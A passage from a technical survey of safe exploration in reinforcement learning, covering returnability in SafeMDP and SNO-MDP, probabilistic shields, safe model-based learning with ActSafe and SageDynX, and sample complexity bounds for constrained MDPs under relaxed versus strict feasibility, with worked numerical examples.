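- The controller in use when the change happens doesn't cause a crash before the alarm.
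- The backup is safe under all conditions that can arise.

The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from these conditions. Li and colleagues list the method as having no safety guarantee, which is fair if nobody can show that the alarm is reliable. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold can be large during exploration, since SafeOpt tries decisions with wide intervals. The threshold is much smaller once the algorithm has settled on its best controller. In simulation and on a small real quadcopter, their method stayed safe through changes that made standard SafeOpt fail.

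When the conditions hold, each stretch between two changes is a stationary problem. SafeOpt's near-optimality theorem should then apply to each stretch that lasts until the deadline, with the backup as S0. There is no L̄ to subtract, and no forgetting kernel limits accuracy. But the learner discards everything it learned before the change, including what still holds.

This approach handles gradual change poorly. When Li and colleagues ran the event-triggered method on the moving circle, it had 84.4 percent fewer violations than SafeOpt, while TVSafeOpt had 99.99 percent fewer. It detected in one cycle that the starting decision had become unsafe, but missed the same change in a later one. Its regret was slightly lower than TVSafeOpt's, but by less than the variation between runs. On the compressors, however, demand, pressure and wear changed so much that they kept triggering the alarm. The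 safe set soon became empty, so Li and colleagues left the method out of that comparison.

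## Exploring safely when each decision changes the state

The operator at the compressor station can return to the starting setting after any trial, but a rover on Mars can't always go back. If it drives down a slope that is too steep to climb, it may end up on flat, harmless ground with no safe way out. A learner whose decisions change its state has to check both that a move leads somewhere safe and that it can get back.

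### The way back

Suppose a rover explores six cells in two rows, with cells 1, 2 and 3 above cells 4, 5 and 6. It can drive along either row in both directions, or stay where it is. It can slide down from cell 1 to cell 4 and from cell 2 to cell 5, but it can't climb back up. It can drive both ways on a ramp between cells 3 and 6. The rover can measure cells from a distance, and a cell is safe if its safety value is at least zero. So far the rover has driven only along the top row.

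| Cell | Safety interval | Exits | Safe space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2, 4 | pessimistic and optimistic |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1, 3, 5 | pessimistic and optimistic |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 2, 6 | pessimistic and optimistic |
| 4 | −0.7 to −0.1 | 5 | neither |
| 5 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 4, 6 | optimistic only |
| 6 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 3, 5 | optimistic only |

Cell 5 is safe, but its exits lead to cell 4, which is unsafe, and cell 6, which might be too. A rover that slid into cell 5 would have to stay there or risk entering cell 6.

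Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause addressed this problem in 2016 with an algorithm called SafeMDP. As Wachi and colleagues describe it, the learner may enter a new state only if the state passes three tests:

- *Certification*: the new state passes the Lipschitz test from some state already in the set.
- *Reachability*: a single move leads to the new state from a state already in the set.
- *Returnability*: some sequence of moves leads from the new state back to the set, passing only through certified states.

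Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call this set the *pessimistic safe space*. They also define an *optimistic safe space*, which uses upper safety bounds instead of lower ones, so it contains every state the data have not yet ruled out. If a new reading raises cell 6's lower bound above zero, cells 5 and 6 both join the pessimistic space, because the rover can then leave cell 5 through cells 6 and 3.

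Returnability protects reward in some systems and safety in others. A rover that can stop is safe in cell 5 but will never collect a reward anywhere else, whereas an aircraft that has to keep moving would be in danger there.

In a stationary problem, a certified path back to safe states remains valid. If safety changes over time, the path must lead to states that will still be safe when the learner arrives. Wachi and colleagues point out that this makes the definition of the safe space circular, since the safe space at one step depends on the safe space at the next. They avoid this by replacing the later space with a smaller set, computed from current lower bounds on safety and a limit on how fast safety can change.

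### Exploring for safety first and reward second

SafeMDP explores but is not designed to maximize reward. Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP (for "safe near-optimal"), adds a second stage to maximize reward, much as StageOpt does for problems without states.

In the first stage, the rover drives to the expander with the widest safety interval, taking the shortest path inside the pessimistic space and measuring reward and safety on the way. It repeats this until, as in StageOpt, no expander's interval is wider than ε. In the second stage, the rover stays inside the space it has certified and plans as if each state's reward were at the top of its interval. This optimism leads it to states with uncertain rewards, where it either finds a high reward or rules one out.

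The safety theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the rover enters is safe. By some step no later than t*, the pessimistic space also contains every state in the reachable safe set, which here includes only states that the rover can both enter and leave safely. The deadline t* is the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β γ) ≥ b₁ |R̄_0(S0)| D / ε².

This is the same as SafeOpt's formula except for D, the *diameter* of the MDP. The diameter is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, using the policy that gets there fastest. SafeOpt can measure any certified decision in the next round, but the rover may need up to D steps to reach its next target. Because the rover has to stay on safe ground, the relevant distance is along safe routes.

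With the earlier numbers for SafeOpt, 50 reachable decisions gave a bound of about 207,000 rounds. A 5-by-10 grid has a diameter of 13, so the bound for a rover there is about 2.6 million steps. Like SafeOpt's bound, this one is very loose, and it also doesn't account for the readings the rover takes between targets.

The optimality theorem covers all but t* steps. At each of the other steps, with high probability, the rover's expected future reward is within ε_V of the best it could earn from its current state while staying in the reachable safe set. Future rewards are discounted, so with a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, the most the rover could ever earn is V_max = 100. The allowed loss is

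ε_V = V_max (δ + w / R_max),

where R_max is the maximum reward per step and w is the remaining uncertainty about rewards. With δ = 0.05 and the numbers above, w is about 0.002 and ε_V is about 5.2. Nearly all of that comes from δ, which more exploration does not reduce. The user has to choose a smaller δ to get a tighter guarantee.

Without returnability, a comparison from the current state would mean little. A rover stuck in cell 5 could be doing as well as possible from there while missing almost all the reward it could have earned elsewhere.

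Two steps in the paper look too strong. The formula for w assumes that reward uncertainty is small everywhere after t* steps, but the lemma behind it limits only the average uncertainty at the states the rover has visited, and the rover chose those states to learn about safety. The optimism in the second stage should eventually correct this, though perhaps not within t* steps. The multiplier on the safety interval is also too small for the safety guarantee. In this example it is 1.24, but the cited theorem supports 1.53.

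The theorems also assume that moves have no random outcomes and that the rover always knows which state it is in and where each move will lead. Safety and reward must both be smooth functions with known norm bounds.

### When to stop looking for more safe ground

Like StageOpt, SNO-MDP can waste much of its first stage exploring safe states with low rewards. Wachi and Sui's early-stopping test, ES², checks whether leaving the pessimistic space could still lead to higher rewards. It assigns the lowest reward consistent with the data to each state inside that space, and the highest to each state that is only in the optimistic space. The rover then computes the best policy under these rewards. If that policy never leaves the pessimistic space, the safety search ends.

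For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the best reward inside the space is at least 0.6, in cell 3. Staying there forever is worth at least 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If the reward in cell 6 could be as high as 0.8, staying there could be worth 8, so the search continues. If further readings show that the reward in cells 5 and 6 can't exceed 0.5, the search ends, even though it is still uncertain whether cell 6 is safe.

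The optimality theorem still holds for ES² when t* is replaced by the actual stopping time. The rover has fewer readings when it stops early, so the allowed loss is larger. In the earlier example, stopping after 26,000 steps instead of 2.6 million would raise ε_V from about 5.2 to about 7.0.

ES² assumes that every state in the optimistic space will turn out to be safe, so one attractive state that is unlikely to be safe can keep the search going for a long time. The practical version, P-ES², accounts for how likely each state is to be safe. When the rover plans a move into an uncertain state, P-ES² includes the chance that the rover gets stuck permanently in an imaginary state with no reward.

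This version loses the optimality theorem because it can give up on a safe state that has the highest reward. With a multiplier of 2.56, cell 6's safety interval corresponds to a 90 percent chance of being safe. A possible value of 8 then has an expected value of 7.2, still more than 6. But P-ES² applies the 90 percent again at every step the rover spends in the cell, as if the cell could become unsafe each time. This reduces the value to about 3.8, so the rover would stop searching. Safety is unaffected because both tests only determine when the search ends, and the rover stays in the pessimistic space under both.

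### Results on a grid and on Mars terrain

Wachi and Sui first tested SNO-MDP on random 20 by 20 grids. It reached the optimal reward once it moved to its second stage, and P-ES² reached it sooner than ES². SafeExpOpt-MDP, a 2018 method that looks for reward and safe states at the same time, sometimes got stuck at a local optimum.

The second test used elevation data from Mars, on a grid of 40 by 30 cells. Slopes steeper than 25 degrees counted as unsafe, and the rewards were random but smooth. The table gives the total reward over the run, as a share of what a rover with full knowledge would have earned:

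| Method | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action in either test. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP earned less than SafeExpOpt-MDP, which has no optimality guarantee. This was probably because SNO-MDP spent so much of the run exploring.

The tests provide little evidence about returnability. The rover could stay or move up, down, left or right, and safety depended only on the cell it was in, so it could undo any move by making the opposite one. Neither map had a dead end like cell 5. The experiments also fixed β at 2 instead of using the formula, so the absence of accidents doesn't confirm the safety theorem.

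### When the way back is uncertain

If the rover knows where every move leads, checking for a way back is a simple route search. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) showed in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that the check becomes much harder when the rover is uncertain where its moves lead.

In this model, an explorer leaves a home state and someone calls it back at a random time. The explorer has a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might work. Its policy is safe at level p if some return policy would get it home with probability at least p, averaged over the belief and the recall time.

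The same return policy has to work in every possible environment. Suppose the way home from a canyon is to the left in one environment and to the right in another, and the wrong turn leads over a cliff. A way home exists in both, but an explorer that can't tell which environment it is in has only an even chance of taking it.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that enforcing this constraint exactly is NP-hard. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. For any such formula, they construct an environment where the way home passes through a series of gates, one for each clause. Each gate has three doors, one for each term, and a door opens only if its term is true. The explorer doesn't know the variables' values and considers every combination equally likely, so it has some chance of getting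 home if and only if at least one combination satisfies the formula. A polynomial-time method for checking whether a safe exploration policy exists would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which no known method can do.

A lower limit on the chance of return is much easier to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the uncertain environment with a single average one and subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. The explorer can then find the best return policy with an ordinary MDP solver and the best exploration policy with a constrained MDP solver. Any policy that passes this stricter test is safe, but the test can also reject good policies.

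For example, suppose the only way home is a slope that is climbable with probability 0.8. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and the explorer can retry after a failure, so its return looks certain. The penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The explorer needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the method puts the chance of return at 0.6. If the required chance were 0.7, the explorer would avoid going down the slope, even though its actual chance of return, 0.8, is high enough.

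Even this cautious method can learn more than one that ignores safety. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees, so this map did have dead ends. They measured learning by the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the terrain:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
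| --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. Where mistakes are permanent, some caution is necessary for learning as well as for safety, although too much slows it down. (Traps that give no warning at all are a harder problem, which a later section covers.)

### Shields

A *shield* is a separate component that blocks unsafe actions so an ordinary learning algorithm can choose among the rest. Prajapat and colleagues note that such methods usually lose the original algorithm's optimality guarantee. A shield that blocks too much can prevent the learner from reaching the best policy.

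Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this loss when the parts of the dynamics that affect safety are known. They limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The shield first computes an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from each state. It then gives the learner a risk budget, which starts at that limit. With each action, the learner assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, can't exceed the current budget, and no state can get less than its lowest achievable risk.

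Suppose the risk limit is 0.05, and an action leads to a narrow ledge with probability 0.1 and to a safe corridor otherwise. The best route from the ledge has a 0.4 chance of a fall. A shield that blocked every state with a risk above 0.05 would rule out this route. With a risk budget, the learner can assign a risk of 0.4 to the ledge and 0 to the corridor, for an average of 0.04.

Any policy that depends only on the current state and the remaining budget is safe during and after training. If the shield uses the exact lowest achievable risks, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all safe policies. If the shield uses upper bounds on those risks instead, the loss in reward tends to zero as the bounds tighten, provided some policy keeps the risk strictly below the limit.

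The theorem guarantees that an optimal policy is available under the shield, but the learning algorithm still has to find it. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments, which included a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 safety-relevant states, a standard algorithm with the shield stayed safe throughout. It came close to the maximum reward in the four grid problems where the maximum was known, but it generally learned more slowly than without the shield.

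Later work builds shields from learned models. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities and allows only policies that are safe for all of them. More data shrink the set, so the shield blocks less and the learner's reward can approach the optimum. In the paper's experiments, shields based on a single best estimate sometimes allowed violations of the safety limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model, shield and policy together during learning. It assumes that the environment is static and that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not.

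*ProSh* (2025) does not use a model of the environment. Its safety guarantee depends on how accurately a learned function estimates the risk of a backup policy, and that estimate is likely to be least accurate early in training. Its theory covers only deterministic environments.

### Learning how the system moves

Most shields assume a limited number of states. For a car or a drone, whose position and speed vary continuously, the learner can use a Gaussian process to model how each action changes the state. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies SafeOpt's approach to whole policies in this setting. The learner starts with a set of policies known to be safe. It adds another if that policy's expected cost, plus an allowance for how much it differs from a policy already in the set, would stay within the limit under every plausible model.

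ActSafe also has two stages: it first runs the safe policies predicted to reveal most about the dynamics, then maximizes reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. After a finite number of episodes, the recommended policy is ε-optimal among the policies the learner could reach in a given number of expansions, and later recommendations remain so. The bound on the number of episodes grows with the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

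ActSafe needs no returnability test because someone resets the system after every episode. Its safety guarantee is also weaker than SNO-MDP's, since it limits only the average cost.

With Gaussian process models of a pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that ignored model uncertainty reached a higher final reward but was unsafe. For robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks, to which the theorem doesn't directly apply. They also allowed an initial 200,000 steps of data collection with no safety requirement. ActSafe then broke the limits much less than the comparison methods, but the initial data collection would have to happen in a simulator or under close supervision.

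Other methods depend on a backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) switches to a precomputed backup policy only when necessary, and proves safety with high probability during and after learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) falls back on an existing safe policy and bounds the reward lost in each episode. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) instead changes a safe policy gradually, running enough test episodes before each change to make the next policy safe with high probability. This method is guaranteed only to approach a policy that no small change would improve, which may be far from the best policy.

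Prajapat and colleagues' method, SageDynX, learns unknown dynamics without resets, so the vehicle always needs a way back to safety. Before each move, SageDynX finds a plan that keeps the vehicle within its limits and returns it to a known safe region under every plausible model of the dynamics. The vehicle usually doesn't complete the return, because once it has collected a useful reading, SageDynX makes a new plan from the vehicle's current state, as long as that plan also includes a way back.

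The vehicle may not reach the place it is sent to measure, because its response to its controls is not yet known. The method therefore chooses a place that is informative under at least one plausible model. If the vehicle arrives, it takes the planned reading. If it ends up far from the planned path, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the readings from the trip help to correct it.

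In simulations of a racing car and a drone, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of a method that explored first and optimized later. ES² also did better than full exploration on the Mars terrain, though by a smaller margin.

The optimality guarantee is hard to achieve over long plans because small model errors can build up. If the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, an error of 0.001 per step can grow to about 0.19 after 20 steps, compared with 0.02 if the constant is 1. The vehicle must stay within its safety limits even under the worst of these errors, so a poor model restricts it to cautious plans. To approach the optimum, the vehicle has to learn the dynamics accurately enough to certify better plans. Random disturbances limit how close it can get, because the smallest achievable ε grows in proportion to their size.

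## Limits on average cost and the samples they require

The Mars rover had to be safe in every state it entered, but a limit on average cost is less demanding. For example, a battery-powered sensor may have to keep its average power consumption low, although a single burst of transmission does no harm. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can express such limits. The main sample-complexity theorems for CMDPs concern only the policy returned at the end, so they need no initial safe set.

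### The problem as a linear program

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study a process with S states and A actions that has no fixed end. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and a safety score c(s, a), both between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ below 1 gives later steps less weight. A policy π has the expected totals

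V_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)] and V_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)],

and the problem is to

maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≥ b.

Both totals lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Requiring a minimum safety score is equivalent to setting a maximum cost, because a step's cost can be defined as 1 − c.

Suppose a sensor has one state and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and b = 5. Its safety score measures the power it saves.

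| Action | Reward per step | Safety score per step | V_r if always chosen | V_c if always chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send fast | 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Send slowly | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |

Always sending fast breaks the limit, and always sending slowly gets no reward. The sensor does best by choosing each action with probability 1/2, which gives V_r = 5 and V_c = 5. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, but a CMDP often has none.

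If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can solve a CMDP as a linear program. The variables are the policy's *occupancy measure*, μ(s, a), which is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Both totals are linear in μ, so the program is to

maximize Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≥ b,

Σₐ μ(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′) for every state s,

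and μ(s, a) ≥ 0.

ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The equation for each state requires its visits to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. Dividing μ(s, a) by its total over all actions in s gives the probability of choosing a there. For the sensor, the two occupancies must add up to 10, and the safety limit allows at most 5 for sending fast, so the probability of sending fast is 5/10.

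The linear program also shows that, with L safety limits, some best policy randomizes in at most L states, a result that *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also gives. With one limit, for example, some best solution is at a corner of the feasible region, where at most S + 1 variables are positive. Each state the policy visits needs at least one positive variable, so at most one state can have two, and the policy randomizes only in that state.

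The best policy in a CMDP can depend on where the process starts, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy can be best from every starting state. Suppose sensors at sites A and B stay where they are, and always sending fast earns 10 at A but 4 at B. If a sensor is equally likely to be at either site, the best policy is to send fast at A and slowly at B, which gives an average V_c of exactly 5. If every sensor is at A, the same policy has a V_c of 4 and breaks the limit. A CMDP guarantee therefore remains valid only if the starting distribution stays the same. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives upper bounds on the best reward under a new starting distribution, so a user can estimate, without solving the problem again, how much an old policy might lose.

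### A price on safety

Instead of enforcing the limit directly, the learner can attach a price λ ≥ 0 to safety and maximize the *Lagrangian*,

V_r(π) + λ (V_c(π) − b).

For a fixed *Lagrange multiplier* λ, maximizing the Lagrangian means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r + λc. Because the constrained problem can be written as a linear program, there is a multiplier λ\* for which the highest value of the Lagrangian equals the best reward under the limit.

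For the sensor, always sending fast gives 10 − λ, and always sending slowly gives λ. The larger of these two values is smallest at λ\* = 5, where both equal 5. λ\* is also the rate at which reward rises as the safety limit is lowered. Lowering the limit from 5 to 4.9 lets the sensor send fast 55 percent of the time, which raises its reward by 0.5.

Knowing λ\* is not enough to find the best policy. At λ\* = 5, every mix of the sensor's two actions has the same Lagrangian value, so an ordinary MDP solver might return the policy of always sending fast, which breaks the limit.

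The *Slater constant* ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the limit:

ζ = max V_c(π) − b.

It is 1 for the sensor, because always sending slowly gives a total of 6. A positive ζ is usually a mild requirement because people often know a policy that meets the limit with room to spare, as *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) notes. A large ζ also keeps the price low. If π_c is the safest policy, its Lagrangian value at λ\* is V_r(π_c) + λ\*ζ, which can't exceed the best reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so

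λ\* ≤ 1 / (ζ(1−γ)).

For the sensor, this bound is 10, twice the actual price. If ζ were 0.1, the bound would be 100.

### Learning a model and adjusting the price

Vaswani and colleagues assume that the learner has a *generative model*, a simulator that can produce a random next state for any chosen state and action. They treat r and c as known, since these are easier to learn than the transition probabilities. Their algorithm has four steps:

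1. Draw N next states for every pair of a state and an action, and use the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities.
2. Choose a working limit b′, slightly below b for relaxed feasibility or slightly above it for strict feasibility.
3. Starting from λ = 0, repeatedly solve the ordinary MDP with reward r + λc, then raise the price if the resulting policy falls short of b′ and lower it if the policy has room to spare.
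4. Return a mixture of all the policies found, from which the user draws one at random and follows it.

The algorithm updates the Lagrange multiplier λ using λ ← λ − η(V_c − b′), where η is a step size and V_c is the policy's estimated safety total. It also keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum.

With η = 0.4 and b′ = 5, the sensor's price rises from 0 to 4.8 over the first 13 rounds, and the algorithm chooses to send fast in each of them. The price then alternates between 5.2 and 4.8, so the algorithm alternates between slow and fast. After 1,000 rounds, 506 of the policies send fast and 494 send slowly, so the mixture has a V_c of 4.988, which is 0.012 below b′. More rounds would reduce this shortfall and would take computing time but no new samples, because the learner collects all its data in the first step.

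The mixture meets the limit only on average over the draw. About half the time, the user draws the policy that always sends fast, and the sensor then has an expected total of 4 for as long as it operates. Averaging the policies' occupancy measures would instead give a single policy that randomizes at each step and has the same V_r and V_c, but computing it exactly requires the true transition probabilities.

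The algorithm adds small random amounts to the rewards and rounds each constraint's Lagrange multiplier to the nearest point on a grid. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) explain that these steps matter for the proof because the learner chooses its policies using the same data that it uses to evaluate them, so it may favour policies that look good only because of errors in the data. Rounding leaves a finite number of MDPs to consider, and the random amounts ensure that, in every state of each MDP, the best action is better than the others by a clear margin. The proof can then bound the errors for all of these policies at once.

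This saves many samples when there are many states. According to Vaswani and colleagues, a learner could use any CMDP solver on the estimated model and still get a guarantee, but the bound would grow with S² instead of S.

### The cost of meeting the limit exactly

Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may fall short of b by up to ε. Vaswani and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

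SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples to return an ε-optimal policy with high probability. Ordinary MDPs need just as many, so the limit adds almost nothing to the difficulty. Under strict feasibility, where the policy must not fall short at all, the number rises to

SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

The relaxed problem is easier because the learner can lower its working limit to allow for estimation errors. The true best policy then still meets the working limit on the estimated model, so these errors don't force the learner to give up reward. Strict feasibility requires the learner to raise the working limit by some margin Δ, so that a policy that meets it on the estimated model also meets the original limit on the real one.

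Raising the limit can cost reward. To see how much, let π\* be the best policy, and suppose that the learner follows the safest policy π_c with probability Δ/ζ and π\* otherwise. The safety total is then at least

(1 − Δ/ζ) b + (Δ/ζ)(b + ζ) = b + Δ,

so this mixture meets the higher limit. No two policies differ in reward by more than 1/(1−γ), so the mixture loses at most Δ/(ζ(1−γ)). To keep this loss below ε, the margin Δ can be at most εζ(1−γ).

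The learner's estimates of V_c must then be accurate to within about Δ. With N samples for each state and action, the typical error is on the order of 1/√((1−γ)³N), so N must be about 1/((1−γ)³Δ²). Substituting εζ(1−γ) for Δ gives the strict bound. It exceeds the relaxed bound by a factor of

ε²/Δ² = 1 / (ζ(1−γ))².

With γ = 0.9, this is 100/ζ²:

| Slater constant ζ | ζ as a share of the largest possible total | Strict bound divided by relaxed bound |
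| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10,000 |

The limit in the first row has no effect. Totals can't exceed 10, so ζ can be 10 only if b is zero, and every policy meets a limit of zero. For any γ, the ratio depends only on the middle column. When γ = 0.99, totals can reach 100, so a Slater constant of 10 would again multiply the number of samples by 100.

The sensor example shows why small errors matter so much. Suppose the learner estimates the slow setting's safety total as 5.9 instead of 6. To be sure of meeting the limit, it must send slowly about 53 percent of the time, which loses about 0.26 in reward. Now suppose the true totals are 4.9 for fast and 5.1 for slow, so that ζ is 0.1. With the same error of 0.1, the learner estimates the slow setting's total as exactly 5, so it must always send slowly and loses the entire reward of 5.

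Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which holds in the worst case when γ is close enough to 1 and ε is small enough. Their proof uses a family of nearly identical CMDPs. Each offers a branch with no reward and a high safety score, and many rewarding branches that don't meet the safety limit on their own. In most of them, one action in one state is slightly more likely to keep the process in a rewarding state. This raises the action's reward and safety totals by only about εζ(1−γ), which a learner without a safety limit could ignore. With the limit, the extra safety lets the best policy use the rewarding branch more often, which raises its reward by about ε. The learner doesn't know which action is better, so it has to examine all SA possibilities at this finer accuracy.

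### Neither goal is so expensive alone

The following example uses S = 100, A = 5, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1. Its results leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparison.

| Goal | Order of the bound | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meet the limit, with any reward | SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) | 500,000 |
| Be ε-optimal, missing the limit by at most ε | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 50 million |
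| Be ε-optimal and meet the limit exactly | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | 5 billion |

The first row follows from the result for ordinary MDPs because the learner can ignore the reward and bring the safety score within ζ/2 of its maximum, which leaves a margin of at least ζ/2. If ζ falls to 0.1, each of the first two goals takes 50 million samples, while the third takes 500 billion.

In this example, finding a safe policy is therefore still no harder than finding a near-optimal one, but most of the samples needed for a near-optimal policy are now needed to make it exactly safe. Safety limits added little to the difficulty of Camilleri and colleagues' best-arm problem, where the answer only had to be safe to within a small tolerance, much like relaxed feasibility. In a CMDP, the learner can also mix policies until no slack is left, so whenever the limit reduces the achievable reward, the best policy meets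 the limit exactly. Any error in the estimated safety total then forces the learner to give up reward or risk breaking the limit.

The number of samples needed rises gradually as the tolerance for missing the safety limit shrinks. If the reward may fall short by ε = 0.1 but the safety total by only 0.05, the learner needs estimates twice as accurate as under relaxed feasibility, which takes about four times as many samples. Smaller tolerances require more samples until they reach εζ(1−γ), or 0.01 in this example. Below that, the learner might as well meet the limit exactly. An engineer who has already built a safety margin into b may therefore need far fewer samples by accepting relaxed feasibility.

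The algorithm uses ζ to set its margin, but the user doesn't have to know ζ. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within 20 percent by maximizing the safety score with increasing accuracy until the estimate is clearly larger than its error. This takes about the number of samples given in the first row of the table, so it adds little to the total.

The bounds describe the hardest problems of a given size, and some problems need fewer samples. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) proves a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², again allowing violations of up to ε. The linear program has a finite number of corners, and once the learner has identified a best one, it only has to solve a set of linear equations for the policy. The learner also adjusts the limit as samples arrive, so using too much of a resource early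 leaves less for later. The bound depends on a gap that measures how much better the best corner is than the others.

However, this bound grows much faster with the number of states. Without any safety limits, it is on the order of S⁴A/((1−γ)⁴ε) divided by the gap. For 10 states, γ = 0.9 and a gap of 1, it improves on the usual bound only when ε is below about 0.0001, before counting its extra logarithmic factors. The result is mainly evidence that the number of samples doesn't have to grow as 1/ε² on every problem.

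### Average rewards, large state spaces and several limits

Later work finds the same increase in required samples for strict feasibility in other settings. In the table, H is the length of an episode, d is the number of features in a linear model, and m is the number of limits. B and W describe how slowly a process without episodes settles into its long-run behavior.

| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
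| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted reward | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Average reward per step | SA(B+W)/ε² | SA(B+W)/(ε²ζ²) |
| Linear model | d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) |
| Several limits | mSA/((1−γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Episodes, without a simulator | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

Discounting suits problems where early rewards matter more, but every step may matter equally for a sensor that runs for years. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) therefore limits the long-run average safety score. B bounds the expected time until the process enters the states it will keep revisiting, and W bounds how much the starting state can affect accumulated reward or safety beyond the long-run average. The Slater constant is now a margin per step, so the ratio is 1/ζ². A margin of 0.1 per step multiplies the number of samples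 by 100, as a total margin of 1 did with γ = 0.9.

Wei and colleagues' algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ very close to 1, and its upper bounds require a condition on how much random variation can accumulate over time. The lower bound matching the W part of the strict bound applies to any sampling plan, but the lower bound for the B part applies only to learners that sample every state and action equally often. A learner that distributed its samples more cleverly might therefore do better on processes that take a long time to settle.

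Any bound proportional to S is useless for very large state spaces. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) assumes that rewards, safety scores and transition probabilities are all linear functions of d known features. The learner then needs to sample only about d well-chosen state-action pairs. With a million states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the ordinary relaxed bound is 500 billion samples, while the linear bound with 20 features is 400 million.

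The analysis also shows that the extra reward loss from requiring strict feasibility isn't specific to one MDP solver. If the solver and the method for evaluating policies have errors of at most f, the relaxed version loses at most 4f in reward and misses the limit by at most 6f. The strict version meets the limit but can lose 16f/(ζ(1−γ)) in reward. For f = 0.01, ζ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound on reward loss rises from 0.04 to 1.6. The linear bounds may still be too high by a factor of 1/(1−γ), because the known lower bound for linear problems without safety limits is smaller by that factor.

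With m limits, the learner needs m Lagrange multipliers, one for each limit. Buckley and colleagues' bounds grow with m under relaxed feasibility and m³ under strict feasibility, so seven limits multiply them by 7 and 343, respectively. The first factor of m arises because the grid of multipliers has m dimensions, so its number of points grows exponentially with m, and the bounds contain the logarithm of that number. The remaining factor of m² under strict feasibility may be avoidable. If one policy meets every limit with a margin of ζ, mixing in that policy raises all the safety totals at once, and the loss of reward is still at most Δ/(ζ(1−γ)).

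### Learning without a simulator

All the methods above except the last in the table let the learner sample any state and action. The trials are simulated, so breaking the limit does no harm. But the returned policy meets the limit under the simulator's transition probabilities, so the guarantee for the real system depends on how accurate the simulator is.

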